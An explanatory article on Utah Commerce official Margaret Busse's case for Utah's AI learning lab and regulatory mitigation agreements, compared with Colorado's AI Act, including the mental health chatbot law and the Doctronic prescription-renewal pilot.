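# Margaret Busse's defense of Utah's AI learning lab as an alternative to Colorado-style regulation

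## Utah's and Colorado's AI laws of 2024

In the spring of 2024, Utah and Colorado became the first American states to pass broad laws on how private companies use artificial intelligence. Utah set a few disclosure rules and opened an office that studies AI and can give individual companies temporary relief from existing rules. Colorado placed duties on companies whose systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Margaret Woolley Busse, the head of the Utah Department of Commerce, has defended her state's approach. Colorado's law remains the usual point of comparison, although the state repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

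Governor Spencer Cox appointed Busse to his cabinet in January 2021 as the department's executive director, a post now called Commissioner, according to her biography on the Pro-Human AI Initiative's *Pro-Human AI Task Force* page. In June 2023 two Utah legislators, Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss, assembled an AI task force of lawmakers, entrepreneurs, academics and state officials. Busse was a member, according to TechBuzz News (2024). Cullimore and Moss later sponsored the bill that became the Utah AI Policy Act, and Busse led the effort to draft it, according to a profile in Utah Business (2024).

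### The Utah AI Policy Act

Cox signed the act on March 13, 2024, and it took effect on May 1. Cullimore had told a House committee in February that government "should have a light touch", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), fits that description, since its requirements for ordinary businesses take up about two pages.

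Those demands concern generative AI, which the act defines as a system that is trained on data, interacts with a person through text, audio or visual communication, and generates unscripted, human-like output with limited or no human oversight. A business that breaks one of the state's consumer protection statutes cannot defend itself by saying that the AI made the statement or committed the act. The Utah Legislature's *Utah's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of slides for a Senate committee, gives the example of a firm that hires an AI consultancy to generate advertisements. If one of them contains a prohibited likeness of a famous person, the consultancy cannot blame the software. Similarly, under a separate clause, a person who commits a crime with the help of generative AI may still be guilty of it.

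Most businesses have to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI only if the customer asks. The slides give the example of a customer who receives a text message from the outdoor retailer REI with a financing offer and wonders whether a person wrote it. If the customer asks, REI must answer honestly. Anyone providing services that require a license or certificate from the Department of Commerce must disclose the AI without being asked. A therapist's or dentist's practice, for example, must do so aloud at the start of a conversation, or by electronic message before a written exchange. Disclosure does not replace the license, so a company that offers therapy through a chatbot must still meet the requirements for offering therapy.

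Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, a branch of Busse's department, enforces these rules. Its director may fine a business up to $2,500 per violation. A court may also fine the business up to the same amount, order it to stop, and make it surrender the money it earned from the violation, which can then go to the people it injured. Defying an administrative or court order carries a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. The law firm Cooley noted in a comparison of the two states' laws that the act gave individuals no express right to sue. The legislature rewrote the disclosure rules a year later.

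The rest of the act created the Office of AI Policy inside the Department of Commerce and gave the department's executive director, Busse, the power to appoint the office's director. The office runs the learning laboratory, a research program. It picks topics for a "learning agenda", brings in companies, academics and other agencies to study them, and reports its findings and any recommended legislation to a legislative committee before November 30 each year. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, and at the July 2024 launch Cox presented the office as a way to work on AI policy during the rest of the year, TechBuzz News reported. The legislature at first authorized the office and the laboratory for only one year, until May 1, 2025, but extended them before they lapsed.

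### How a regulatory mitigation agreement worked

The office's other tool is the regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract that eases the rules for one company's AI product. Utah had already used similar arrangements in its regulatory sandboxes, programs in which companies test products under relaxed rules and official supervision. It set up one for financial technology in 2019 and a general one in 2021. Jacey Skinner, a lawyer at Ballard Spahr, told IAPP that the financial sandbox drew few companies at first but later did a lot to shape Utah's regulations.

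Under the 2024 text, a company had to join the learning laboratory before it could apply for regulatory mitigation. The office could invite a company or accept its application, and had to consider how useful the company's technology and expertise would be to the learning agenda. The office's rules, in the Utah Administrative Code's *Learning Laboratory Criteria*, also let it consider the company's ties to Utah and any regulatory or criminal history. Under the code's *Regulatory Mitigation* provisions, applying for mitigation required a form, an application fee, an annual fee and, for a corporate applicant, registration in at least one state.

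The company then had to satisfy the office on five points:

- It had the technical expertise to develop and test the product responsibly.
- It had enough money to meet its obligations during the test.
- The product offered potentially substantial benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement.
- It had an effective plan to monitor and minimize those risks.
- The scale, scope and duration of the test were suitably limited.

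The wording on benefits is lenient because a company can meet it with potential benefits that only might exceed the risks. Decisions on applications therefore depended heavily on the judgment of the office, which could consult outside experts but did not have to.

The agreement was a contract between the company, the office and the state agencies that had a stake in the rules. It had to specify the number and types of users the product could have, where the company could offer it, any other limits on its use, the safeguards, and the relief the company would receive.

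The statutory definition of that relief is mostly about penalties. It covers when the company may have to compensate users, a "cure period" in which it can fix a problem before penalties begin, reduced civil fines, and "other terms" suited to the technology. Busse described the program in much the same way at the February hearing, according to IAPP: a developer would have 12 months to test a product, and if the product deceived a customer, the developer could work with regulators on a reduced penalty and make the customer whole. The committee slides also listed "limited exemptions from law" among the possibilities. The act has room for these too, because it refers to requirements that an agreement has waived or modified. The following year, *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (Cox and Busse, 2025) described the program mainly in terms of exemptions.

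A participant remained bound by "all legal and regulatory requirements not expressly waived or modified" in the agreement, so a company with relief from one licensing rule still had to obey every other licensing rule, along with privacy law, consumer law and the criminal code. A contract with Utah agencies also could not suspend federal law.

During the test, the company had to keep records, send the office the reports its agreement required, and immediately report any incident that harmed consumers, breached their privacy or involved unauthorized use of data. The office could also require cybersecurity audits for products it considered higher risk. The act did not require an independent audit of how well the product worked or whom it affected, though an agreement could include one as a safeguard.

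An agreement ran for at most 12 months. The company could request one 12-month extension, at least 30 days before the first term ended. The extension rule in the Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* provisions let the office consider whether the state could learn anything more from an extension. The office could remove a participant at any time and for any reason. A company that broke the law or its agreement risked immediate removal and the full range of civil and criminal penalties. Participation did not mean that the state approved the product, and the state accepted no responsibility for damage the product caused.

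### The Colorado AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) on May 17, 2024, with most of its duties due to begin on February 1, 2026. The law applies mainly to AI systems that help make important decisions about people, whereas Utah's consumer rules apply to AI systems that talk with them.

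The act called a system high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". This meant a decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost of, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI-generated score or recommendation was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. Spreadsheets, spam filters, calculators and other listed everyday tools fell outside the definition unless they made, or were a substantial factor in making, such a decision.

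Colorado's act required companies that built or used high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It defined algorithmic discrimination as the use of AI resulting in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. "Reasonable care" is a vague standard, and the act made it somewhat clearer by listing specific tasks. A company that carried them out was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

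A developer, the company that builds or substantially modifies a system, mainly had to disclose information. It had to tell its customers what kinds of data it had trained the system on, the system's limitations, how it had tested for discrimination, and how they should and should not use the product. It also had to summarize its high-risk systems on its website or in a public inventory, and to warn the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days of learning that a system had caused discrimination or probably had.

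The deployer, the company that uses the system, had more duties. It needed a risk management program, judged against recognized standards such as the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, covering the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks, and the steps taken to address those risks. It had to tell people about the system before using it on them. If the decision went against them, it had to give them the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

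Colorado was also stricter than Utah about chatbots. Any business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers had to tell them, without being asked, that they were interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person.

The act was a liability regime in a limited sense. Companies owed a legal duty of care, much as they do in negligence law, and a breach counted as an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer protection statute. That statute sets a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, counted separately for each consumer or transaction, according to the text published by FindLaw. But the money goes to the state's general fund, and only the attorney general could bring a case, because the act stated that it provided no basis for a private right of action. People could still bring claims under other laws, such as existing discrimination law, and the presumption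 of reasonable care would not have helped the company in a discrimination lawsuit.

A company sued by the attorney general could also escape liability by proving that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognized risk management framework.

### A hiring tool under both laws

Suppose a retailer with 300 employees licenses software that scores résumés, and its recruiters read only the top fifth. Because the score would largely determine who got an interview, Colorado's law would treat the software as a high-risk system. The vendor would have to supply its documentation, and the retailer would need a risk management program and an impact assessment. The retailer would have to notify applicants before the software scored them. It would also have to tell those the software screened out how it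 contributed to the decision and where its data came from, and let them correct errors and appeal. If the retailer discovered that the software was unlawfully screening out older applicants, it would have 90 days to tell the attorney general. Failing to notify 1,000 applicants would, in theory, expose it to penalties of up to $20 million.

A shop with 40 employees that used the same software could skip the risk program, the annual assessment and the website statement if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the vendor's intended uses and met a few other conditions. It would still owe applicants reasonable care, notices and appeals.

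In Utah the retailer would have almost nothing new to do. Software that only scores résumés does not converse with anyone, so the disclosure rules for generative AI would not apply to it. A chatbot that interviewed applicants would count as generative AI, but the duty to answer honestly when asked applies only in connection with laws that the Division of Consumer Protection enforces, and hiring does not clearly fall under those laws. The state's consumer privacy act, for instance, excludes anyone "acting in an employment or commercial context" from its definition of a consumer. Colorado's act defined a consumer as any Colorado resident, including job applicants.

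Biased hiring is still illegal in Utah, because federal and state discrimination law binds employers in both states whether or not they use AI. Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. Colorado added procedures for finding such discrimination early and for telling applicants enough that they might notice it themselves. Utah left applicants and regulators to rely on existing law.

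The retailer could apply to Utah for mitigation, since the learning laboratory's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. But it would have to identify a state rule that was an obstacle, and it is hard to think of one that stops an employer from scoring résumés. Mitigation is far more useful to a company whose product faces a licensing requirement, such as a chatbot that does something close to therapy.

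## Busse's case for studying AI before regulating it

Busse argues that government usually falls behind new technology, so a state should watch AI closely, ease old rules for companies that accept supervision, and pass laws against the specific harms it finds. She made most of this case between February 2024 and June 2025. Since then she has talked more about protecting children and keeping public trust, and has backed more regulation.

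### The argument in 2024

On February 20, 2024, Busse told a House committee that the learning laboratory would let Utah "be agile" in a rapidly changing field, IAPP reported. She also said that the prospect of reduced penalties would encourage small developers to innovate without fear. A hearing slide published by the Utah Legislature gave this reason for studying AI first: "We can't regulate what we don't understand." This can't be true of all regulation, since the same bill imposed disclosure rules immediately, but it is more plausible as a warning against broad or detailed rules.

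At the office's launch on July 8, 2024, Busse said that AI was advancing at "a breakneck pace" and that government found it very difficult to keep up, according to TechBuzz News. Her main example was mental health. Her department licenses therapists, and chatbots had begun to do some of their work. She asked which chatbot activities should require a license, what should protect the intimate information people give chatbots, and how the state should decide what chatbots may do.

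She also said that much of the demand for mental health care was unmet, so Utahns would benefit if the state got this right, KSL's *'Trust in technology'* reported. Zachary Boyd, the Brigham Young University faculty member who led the new office, said regulatory relief would help the state learn. If a product was illegal under a 50-year-old law, the state could allow it temporarily, collect data on it, and use the data to write a permanent rule.

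Mental health chatbots suit this argument well because legislators wrote the licensing laws for human therapists, and it was unclear how much of a therapist's work a chatbot could do safely. According to her profile in Utah Business, Busse had reviewed the state's licensing requirements for mental health workers and concluded that some were outdated and kept people out of the profession. She joked there that she grew up in a household where "regulation was a four-letter word", but said she had come to believe that well-crafted rules can level the playing field.

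In late 2024 Busse and Boyd gave the legislature another reason to act, arguing that legal uncertainty itself causes harm. Some clinicians were avoiding AI, others were using unproven methods, and developers acting in good faith did not know what the law required of them. Within months of the launch, studying AI first had led Busse and Boyd to propose new rules: guidelines for licensed therapists, protections for consumers and a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for developers who meet set standards.

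### The June 2025 article

Busse's fullest statement is the article she published with Governor Cox on June 12, 2025. Combined with her remarks at the launch, it gives an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI changes faster than government can respond.
2. Premature or overly broad rules can stop useful products from reaching the public.
3. Inaction is dangerous too, because it allowed social media to do lasting harm.
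4. A state should therefore observe how people use AI, grant supervised relief from rules that fit it badly, and legislate on specific harms without dictating how companies build AI.

Cox and Busse support the third premise by describing social media companies' invasive data collection and opaque algorithms, which they say contributed to mental health problems among young people. They blame "delayed, fragmented policymaking". For the second premise, they give no example, writing only that "we've seen before" how such regulation can choke off innovation. This gap is significant because a supporter of Colorado's law could readily accept the other two premises.

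Colorado replaced its AI law weeks before the law's delayed start date of June 30, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Some companies may have changed their plans in anticipation, but none had to comply, so nobody can measure how many useful products the law would have delayed or how much discrimination it would have prevented.

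Utah and Colorado differ less over dictating how companies build AI than the last part of the conclusion may suggest. Colorado's act mostly required documentation and assessments. It did not prescribe how to train a model, although its duty of reasonable care might have influenced design. The requirements in Busse and Boyd's own proposals for mental health AI included continuous monitoring, human oversight and third-party audits. The states differed more clearly in that Utah's safe harbor was optional for developers, while Colorado's duties were compulsory for every company they covered.

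### What Busse has said about Colorado

In their June 2025 article, Cox and Busse warn of "overly broad regulation" and mention other policymakers' "focus on high-risk applications", but they do not name Colorado. "High-risk" is the central term of Colorado's act and also a central term of the European Union's AI Act, so they may have had either law or both in mind.

The published accounts of Busse's remarks do not attribute a criticism of Colorado to her. She could hardly have criticized the Colorado AI Act at the February 2024 hearing, three months before Governor Polis signed it. IAPP's report on the hearing mentions Colorado, but the comparison is the reporter's own and concerns the state's earlier privacy law. In June 2025 Busse appeared on a podcast from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. The episode description, *Margaret Busse on Balancing Innovation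 and Protection* (2025), covers the office's objectives, mental health chatbots, deepfakes and AI companions, but does not mention Colorado. The Utah Department of Commerce's *News and Media* page has a video of a panel at that month's AI+ Expo, "The Evolving Demands of AI Governance". Busse may have compared the two states in conversation on such occasions.

Others have compared the two states explicitly. In February 2025, a Deseret News opinion article praised Utah's act and a Montana proposal, and cited Colorado's requirement to report to the attorney general and consumers as an example of burdensome paperwork. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Utah Enacts Multiple Laws Amending and Expanding the State's Regulation* (2025), described Utah as "diverging from Colorado's approach" by adopting a fairly small set of rules for certain uses. Another firm, Reed Smith, was less favorable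 to Utah. In *Colorado's hesitation in pioneering A.I. regulation mirrors similar hesitation*, it called Utah's laws piecemeal and said that none was nearly as comprehensive as Colorado's. Legislative staff in Wyoming also described both acts in a neutral memo on other states' AI laws (Wyoming Legislative Service Office, 2025).

Busse's argument can therefore reasonably be read as a case against a law like Colorado's, but she was arguing against broad early regulation in general.

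### Her answer to the federal moratorium

While Busse was promoting Utah's model, Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI. The House had passed a ten-year ban as part of President Trump's budget bill. A revised Senate version instead made $500 million in AI infrastructure grants conditional on states pausing enforcement of their AI laws, according to KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*.

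Busse wanted Washington to adopt Utah's approach instead of imposing a moratorium, according to her interview in KSL NewsRadio's *As federal government seeks AI moratorium, Utah offers alternative model* (June 24, 2025). She described the approach as a way "to observe and learn" while encouraging innovation and protecting the public. She also said many states had already copied Utah's legislation, though the article does not name any.

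On this question her interests matched Colorado's. The House's ban would have blocked Colorado's act along with Utah's, so opposing it meant leaving other states free to pass laws she might consider too broad. Cox was less neutral and hoped Congress would permit Utah's "smart type of regulation" and prevent "the bad kind".

It is less clear what a national version of Utah's program would do. Utah's office can ease state rules, such as the licensing requirements for therapists. A federal office could ease federal rules, but these often pose different obstacles, and Congress would have to override state law to remove the state ones. A federal learning laboratory also wouldn't resolve the main complaint of the moratorium's supporters, that companies would face conflicting state laws.

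Busse, Cox and Jefferson Moss, by then head of the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity, came closer to addressing that complaint in *National Review*. The *News & Media* page of Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative dates their article to December 18, 2025. They called for a strong national AI framework and presented Utah as an example for it, according to the summary in Utah Policy's *America needs AI that is pro-human*. They also wrote that "Guardrails do not slow innovation" and can accelerate it if "Done right". The June article had also presented innovation and safety as compatible, but it opened with the danger of regulating too much. The December article put more weight on AI companions that engage teenagers in romantic or sexual conversation, on deepfakes, and on AI's ability to exploit people's emotional vulnerabilities.

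### The turn to trust and "pro-human" AI

At a panel in January 2025, Busse was still presenting Utah's framework as "light-touch" (TechBuzz News, 2025). At a Women Tech Council summit later that year, she called it "balanced, light-touch, and focused on innovation", according to another TechBuzz News (2025) report. By the end of the year, she was emphasizing the need to keep AI from manipulating or replacing people.

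Cox announced the Pro-Human AI Initiative at the Utah AI Summit on December 2, 2025. Busse initiated it under his direction, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *Margaret Busse* page. Its two principles are that AI should be "human-guided", meaning people stay in control of it, and "human-enhancing", meaning it expands what they can do. Busse told the summit that the state's AI programs would not matter "unless we use these tools to enhance human life, not replace it", TechBuzz News (2025) reported. In an interview that day, she said of AI that manipulates or harms people, "That's an area we may regulate." FOX 13 News' *Cox announces 'pro-human' AI initiative for Utah* also reported that she said bills were pending on AI companions, chatbots that imitate friendship or other relationships, and on metadata that would identify AI-generated video.

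In early 2026, Busse described AI as facing a "political crisis". She said in KSL's *The trust factor* that Americans had become more anxious than excited about AI, and that without trust "there's going to be a massive backlash". She saw AI companies adopting the business model she blamed for the harms of social media, which was to collect people's data and make money from it. These remarks come from a corrected version of the article. KSL said an earlier version had misquoted her, but did not specify which words were wrong. It also added a clarification about the separate roles of the executive and the legislature in AI policy.

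On February 25, 2026, Utah named the members of a Pro-Human AI Task Force, with Busse and Moss as co-chairs. "We cannot afford to wait for the future to happen to us," Busse said in the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah Announces Pro-Human AI Task Force Members* (2026). She also spoke of protecting children, making AI interactions transparent, and giving businesses "regulatory clarity".

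Busse had talked about trust before. In December 2023, before the AI Policy Act existed, she said in Utah Business' *What Utah's AI industry leaders want you to know* (2023) that "people don't want to participate if trust erodes". At the January 2025 panel, she said that AI companies did not have to adopt a surveillance-driven business model. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today to help lawmakers write* (Banta, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Utah was still letting companies test products under customized oversight while officials studied what rules might be necessary.

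Busse's justification for regulation changed. In 2024 she mostly said the state would get new rules right by studying first. By 2026 she was arguing that AI needed public trust to avoid a backlash, which is a reason to adopt some rules before the evidence is complete. That argument is in some tension with the 2024 slide about not regulating what we don't understand. But the bills she discussed in December 2025 did concern subjects on the office's agenda. She had told a University of Utah symposium earlier that year that her team was working on AI companions and deepfakes, according to KSL's *Utah aims to be at forefront of AI technology*.

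### Whether social media supports waiting

The history of social media is Busse's best evidence that inaction is dangerous, but it could equally support binding rules from the start. If delay caused the harm, a state that studies first risks repeating that harm. At the 2024 launch, Cox himself said that society needs at least a decade to understand a new technology. A regulatory mitigation agreement lasts one or two years, which may be enough to find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but probably not whether years of using one harm a teenager's friendships.

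Busse's side can answer that this kind of study doesn't take a decade. The office opened in July 2024, and by late March 2025 Utah had enacted specific requirements for AI tools that offer mental health services, as Davis Wright Tremaine reported. Cox and Busse say that law came out of the learning laboratory's first study. A general law passed in the early years of social media might also have missed the harms that became apparent later, because legislators would have had to guess what they were.

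Busse's argument is convincing for problems that show up quickly and that Utah's AI office has chosen to study. It is weaker for problems that nobody is examining, and for those that legislators already understand fairly well. Discrimination in hiring, for example, was illegal long before AI, and Colorado's legislators already knew it was harmful. A trial could still have helped them decide which duties would reduce it at an acceptable cost.

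### Who takes part in a voluntary program

Regulatory mitigation is voluntary, so the state gets detailed information only about companies that want relief and will accept supervision. A company that faces no inconvenient rule has little reason to apply, and a careless company may prefer not to be watched. Companies that take part may also gain influence over the rules. Dave Barney, the chief executive of ElizaChat, the first applicant, said at the launch that the more his company told the state, the better its chance to shape policy. That gives companies a reason to be candid, but also to steer the state toward rules that suit them.

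Cox and Busse treat the agreements as one of several ways the state learns about AI. They write that the learning laboratory also consulted hundreds of people for its mental health study, and the laboratory's recommendations can become laws that bind companies that never applied to the program. Utah's consumer protection rules also cover companies outside the program.

This is a good reply to the charge that Utah leaves everyone else unregulated. It does less to solve the information problem, since a consultation mostly yields what people choose to share. Colorado's mandatory assessments and discrimination reports would have cost money, and some of the assessments might have been empty paperwork. But the requirements would have covered companies with something to hide, so a state can also learn from a broad law.

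### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Easing old rules does little for people unfairly rejected by software for a job or a loan, who usually can't tell what happened. Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) argues that "light-touch" understates what Utah does, because the state has decided who is legally responsible when AI takes on roles that people used to perform. It also notes that Utah has not built a full system for governing the risks of consequential AI.

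At the January 2025 panel, Nate Walker of the AI Ethics Lab at Rutgers University said that regulation should address actual harms instead of hypothetical ones, and named hiring, criminal sentencing and health care as areas where biased AI could already do damage. These would be natural subjects for Utah to take up under Busse's standard of legislating on specific harms. TechBuzz News' account of the panel includes her closing remark that AI should reflect "innovation, fairness, and responsibility", but no reply from her on hiring.

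Busse does not directly answer this objection in her published remarks. The best available reply is that the state should enforce existing discrimination law instead of making every company do preventive paperwork. The Deseret News article made a similar argument about consumer harm. This reasoning works better for harms people notice, such as a misleading advertisement, than for a low score an applicant never sees.

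Some evidence from Colorado supports Busse's worry about breadth. Phil Weiser, the state's attorney general, told legislators in May 2025 that impact assessments belonged more logically with the developers of products that could lead to discrimination. He said many organizations that merely used such products were "unprepared for such a requirement" (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). But he was questioning who should carry the duty, and still wanted developers to assess the risk of discrimination.

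Utah could study the problem without changing its approach, because the office chooses its own topics. In June 2025 Cox and Busse listed education, health care and insurance among the regulated sectors that needed attention, all of which Colorado's act also covered. At the University of Utah symposium Busse named health care, education and consumer data privacy as possible topics. Neither list included hiring or lending. To study them well, the office would need records from employers and lenders, few of which would have reason to apply for regulatory relief.

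## What the learning lab produced, 2024 to 2026

The learning laboratory's first study led to a law on mental health chatbots in less than a year. The regulatory mitigation agreements started more slowly, but by October 2026 Utah had signed at least seven, all in health care or mental health. The most disputed one lets an AI system renew prescriptions.

### The mental health study and HB 452

In 2024, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy studied chatbots that people use for mental health support as its first learning agenda. It surveyed licensed professionals in Utah, went on a listening tour, and held panels and focus groups, according to its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), a set of slides for legislators. About 5% of the state's therapists reported that AI had harmed a client. The slides don't describe the harms or give the number of therapists who answered, so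 the figure is better evidence that some harm occurred than of how common it was.

The study led to the three proposals that Busse and Boyd took to legislators in late 2024. The consumer protections would restrict advertising and ban the sale of transcripts and client data. They would also require companies to disclose an app's limitations and put users' well-being ahead of engagement. The guidelines would confirm that licensed therapists may use AI, as long as they protect clients' data, obtain informed consent and remain responsible for the care.

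The safe harbor was for developers whose products do work that normally requires a license. They would owe their customers a duty of care. If they met the state's conditions, such as keeping humans in charge until the product had proved safe, the safe harbor would protect them from unlicensed-practice laws and some negligence claims.

Much of this became HB 452 in 2025. The law limits what companies can do with the personal data of people who use mental health chatbots, restricts targeted advertising, and gives developers who follow set practices a legal defense, according to the office's summary in *Policy Work*. It also requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a chatbot. The office published a separate letter of best practices for therapists.

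HB 452 is the best example of the sequence Busse recommends, but the evidence behind the bill came from surveys and consultation. The office signed its first regulatory mitigation agreement at about the time it presented its proposals, too late for a supervised trial to have shaped them.

### ElizaChat and Dentacor

The lab's first agreement, announced in December 2024, was with ElizaChat, a Utah company whose app lets schools offer teenagers emotional support. Busse said the agreement would advance the technology by "establishing regulatory guardrails and providing certainty" (TechBuzz News, 2024).

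ElizaChat could introduce the app in stages in participating school districts. According to the office's page on *ElizaChat*, the safeguards include parental consent, limits on topics, built-in risk assessments, and immediate referral to a trusted adult when a student appears to be at high risk.

The office says the app does not provide therapy. The company probably still needed relief because it was unclear where supportive conversation ends and licensed therapy begins. The pilot is supposed to test how well the app detects mental health risks and passes them to people, but the office's account of it includes no results.

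The office signed an agreement with Dentacor in May 2025, according to Government Technology's *Utah Looks to AI to Make Prescription Renewals More Efficient*. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the dental pilot tests whether hygienists using an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. It signed its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing on October 23 and 24, 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. The office's signed text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

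Utah ordinarily requires a licensed person to authorize a prescription renewal. For 12 months, the division agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI authorized renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. The agreement relaxed some telehealth requirements as well, including the duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. Privacy and cybersecurity law still applied, and an injured patient could still sue.

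A patient who wants a renewal first verifies their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medications and recent health changes. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system can approve a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

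The AI can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can renew only the 192 drugs on an attached list, which ranges from vitamin E and melatonin to blood thinners, antidepressants and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms.

The original plan reduced human review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviewed every renewal before it went to the pharmacy.
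- For the next 1,000, physicians would review every decision afterward.
- After that, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month.

The plan listed the evaluation measures, such as how often physicians agreed with the AI, but set no passing score for any of them. It also didn't require the reviewing physicians to be independent of the company.

Doctronic supported its application with its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Those are good results, but they concern new complaints, while renewing a long-term prescription depends more on what has changed since a doctor last saw the patient.

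About three months after the launch, the office published an update in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received two monthly reports from the company and no reports of serious safety incidents. In the reported cases where physicians disagreed with the AI, the risk ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

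The pilot was still in its first phase, and the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, though patients and pharmacists had described some, such as round-the-clock service and support for several languages. The update did not include the number of patients who had used the service or how often physicians had overruled it. Doctronic's monthly reports must include the number of approvals and refusals and the rate of agreement with physicians, so the state was collecting more than the update disclosed. The office posts summaries of those reports.

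### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the program immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgment about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without that review can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

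The state refused the next day. Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the director of the licensing division, replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals. They also suggested the board had sidestepped the state's open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting. In May, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the board's call for suspension.

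The state's answer is convincing about the danger to patients at the time, since a physician was checking each prescription. It applies less to the later phases. The physician's checks also meant that the pilot had not yet tested its novel feature, an AI sending renewals to pharmacies on its own.

Critics wanted Doctronic to consult a patient's full medical record, which can show recent laboratory results, new diagnoses and the reason a doctor stopped a drug. Surescripts, by contrast, mostly shows what pharmacies have dispensed. The office replied in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6 that ordinary care often doesn't meet this standard either. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refill requests in batches with limited review, and a Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

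The office conceded in its memo that this comparison was "not a complete defense". A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

The office nevertheless decided not to require patients to share medical records or take a free telehealth visit to get a renewal. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the rule could have shut out people the pilot was meant to help. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take the visit, and document why any patients declined.

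It reasoned in part that the drug list already excluded medications that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memo proposed requiring current laboratory results for patients on three drugs that prevent clots and on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, so the missing records evidently mattered for some drugs on the list.

In the memo, the office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for claims about renewals. According to its later *Frequently Asked Questions*, contracts now bar participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

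The office also removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate, from Doctronic's list. The pilot as a whole had needed 250 prescriptions to leave the first phase, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own, plus the office's approval. The medical board set up a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals.

The program corrected itself fairly quickly, but board members could have raised many of the same concerns before the launch if the state had asked them.

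### Seven agreements by October 2026

In October 2026 Utah announced more clinical pilots, including ones for acne care and postpartum physical therapy, as reported by Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the effort, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. With the earlier agreements, the known participants were:

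| Company | What the AI does | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Offers teenagers emotional support through schools | Announced December 2024 |
| Dentacor | Helps dental hygienists make some diagnoses | May 2025 |
| Doctronic | Renews existing prescriptions | October 2025 |
| Legion Health | Renews existing prescriptions | By October 2026 |
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions | By October 2026 |
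| Nolla Health | Diagnoses and treats mild acne in adults | By October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Screens symptoms and guides physical therapy exercises | By October 2026 |

Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can recommend a new treatment, though only creams and other topical drugs. The office also describes stricter rules for these newer pilots. Two independent physicians must approve every AI-generated prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a rule that should have stopped it. A severe adverse event puts every case back under physician review, and outside auditors check the companies' claims.

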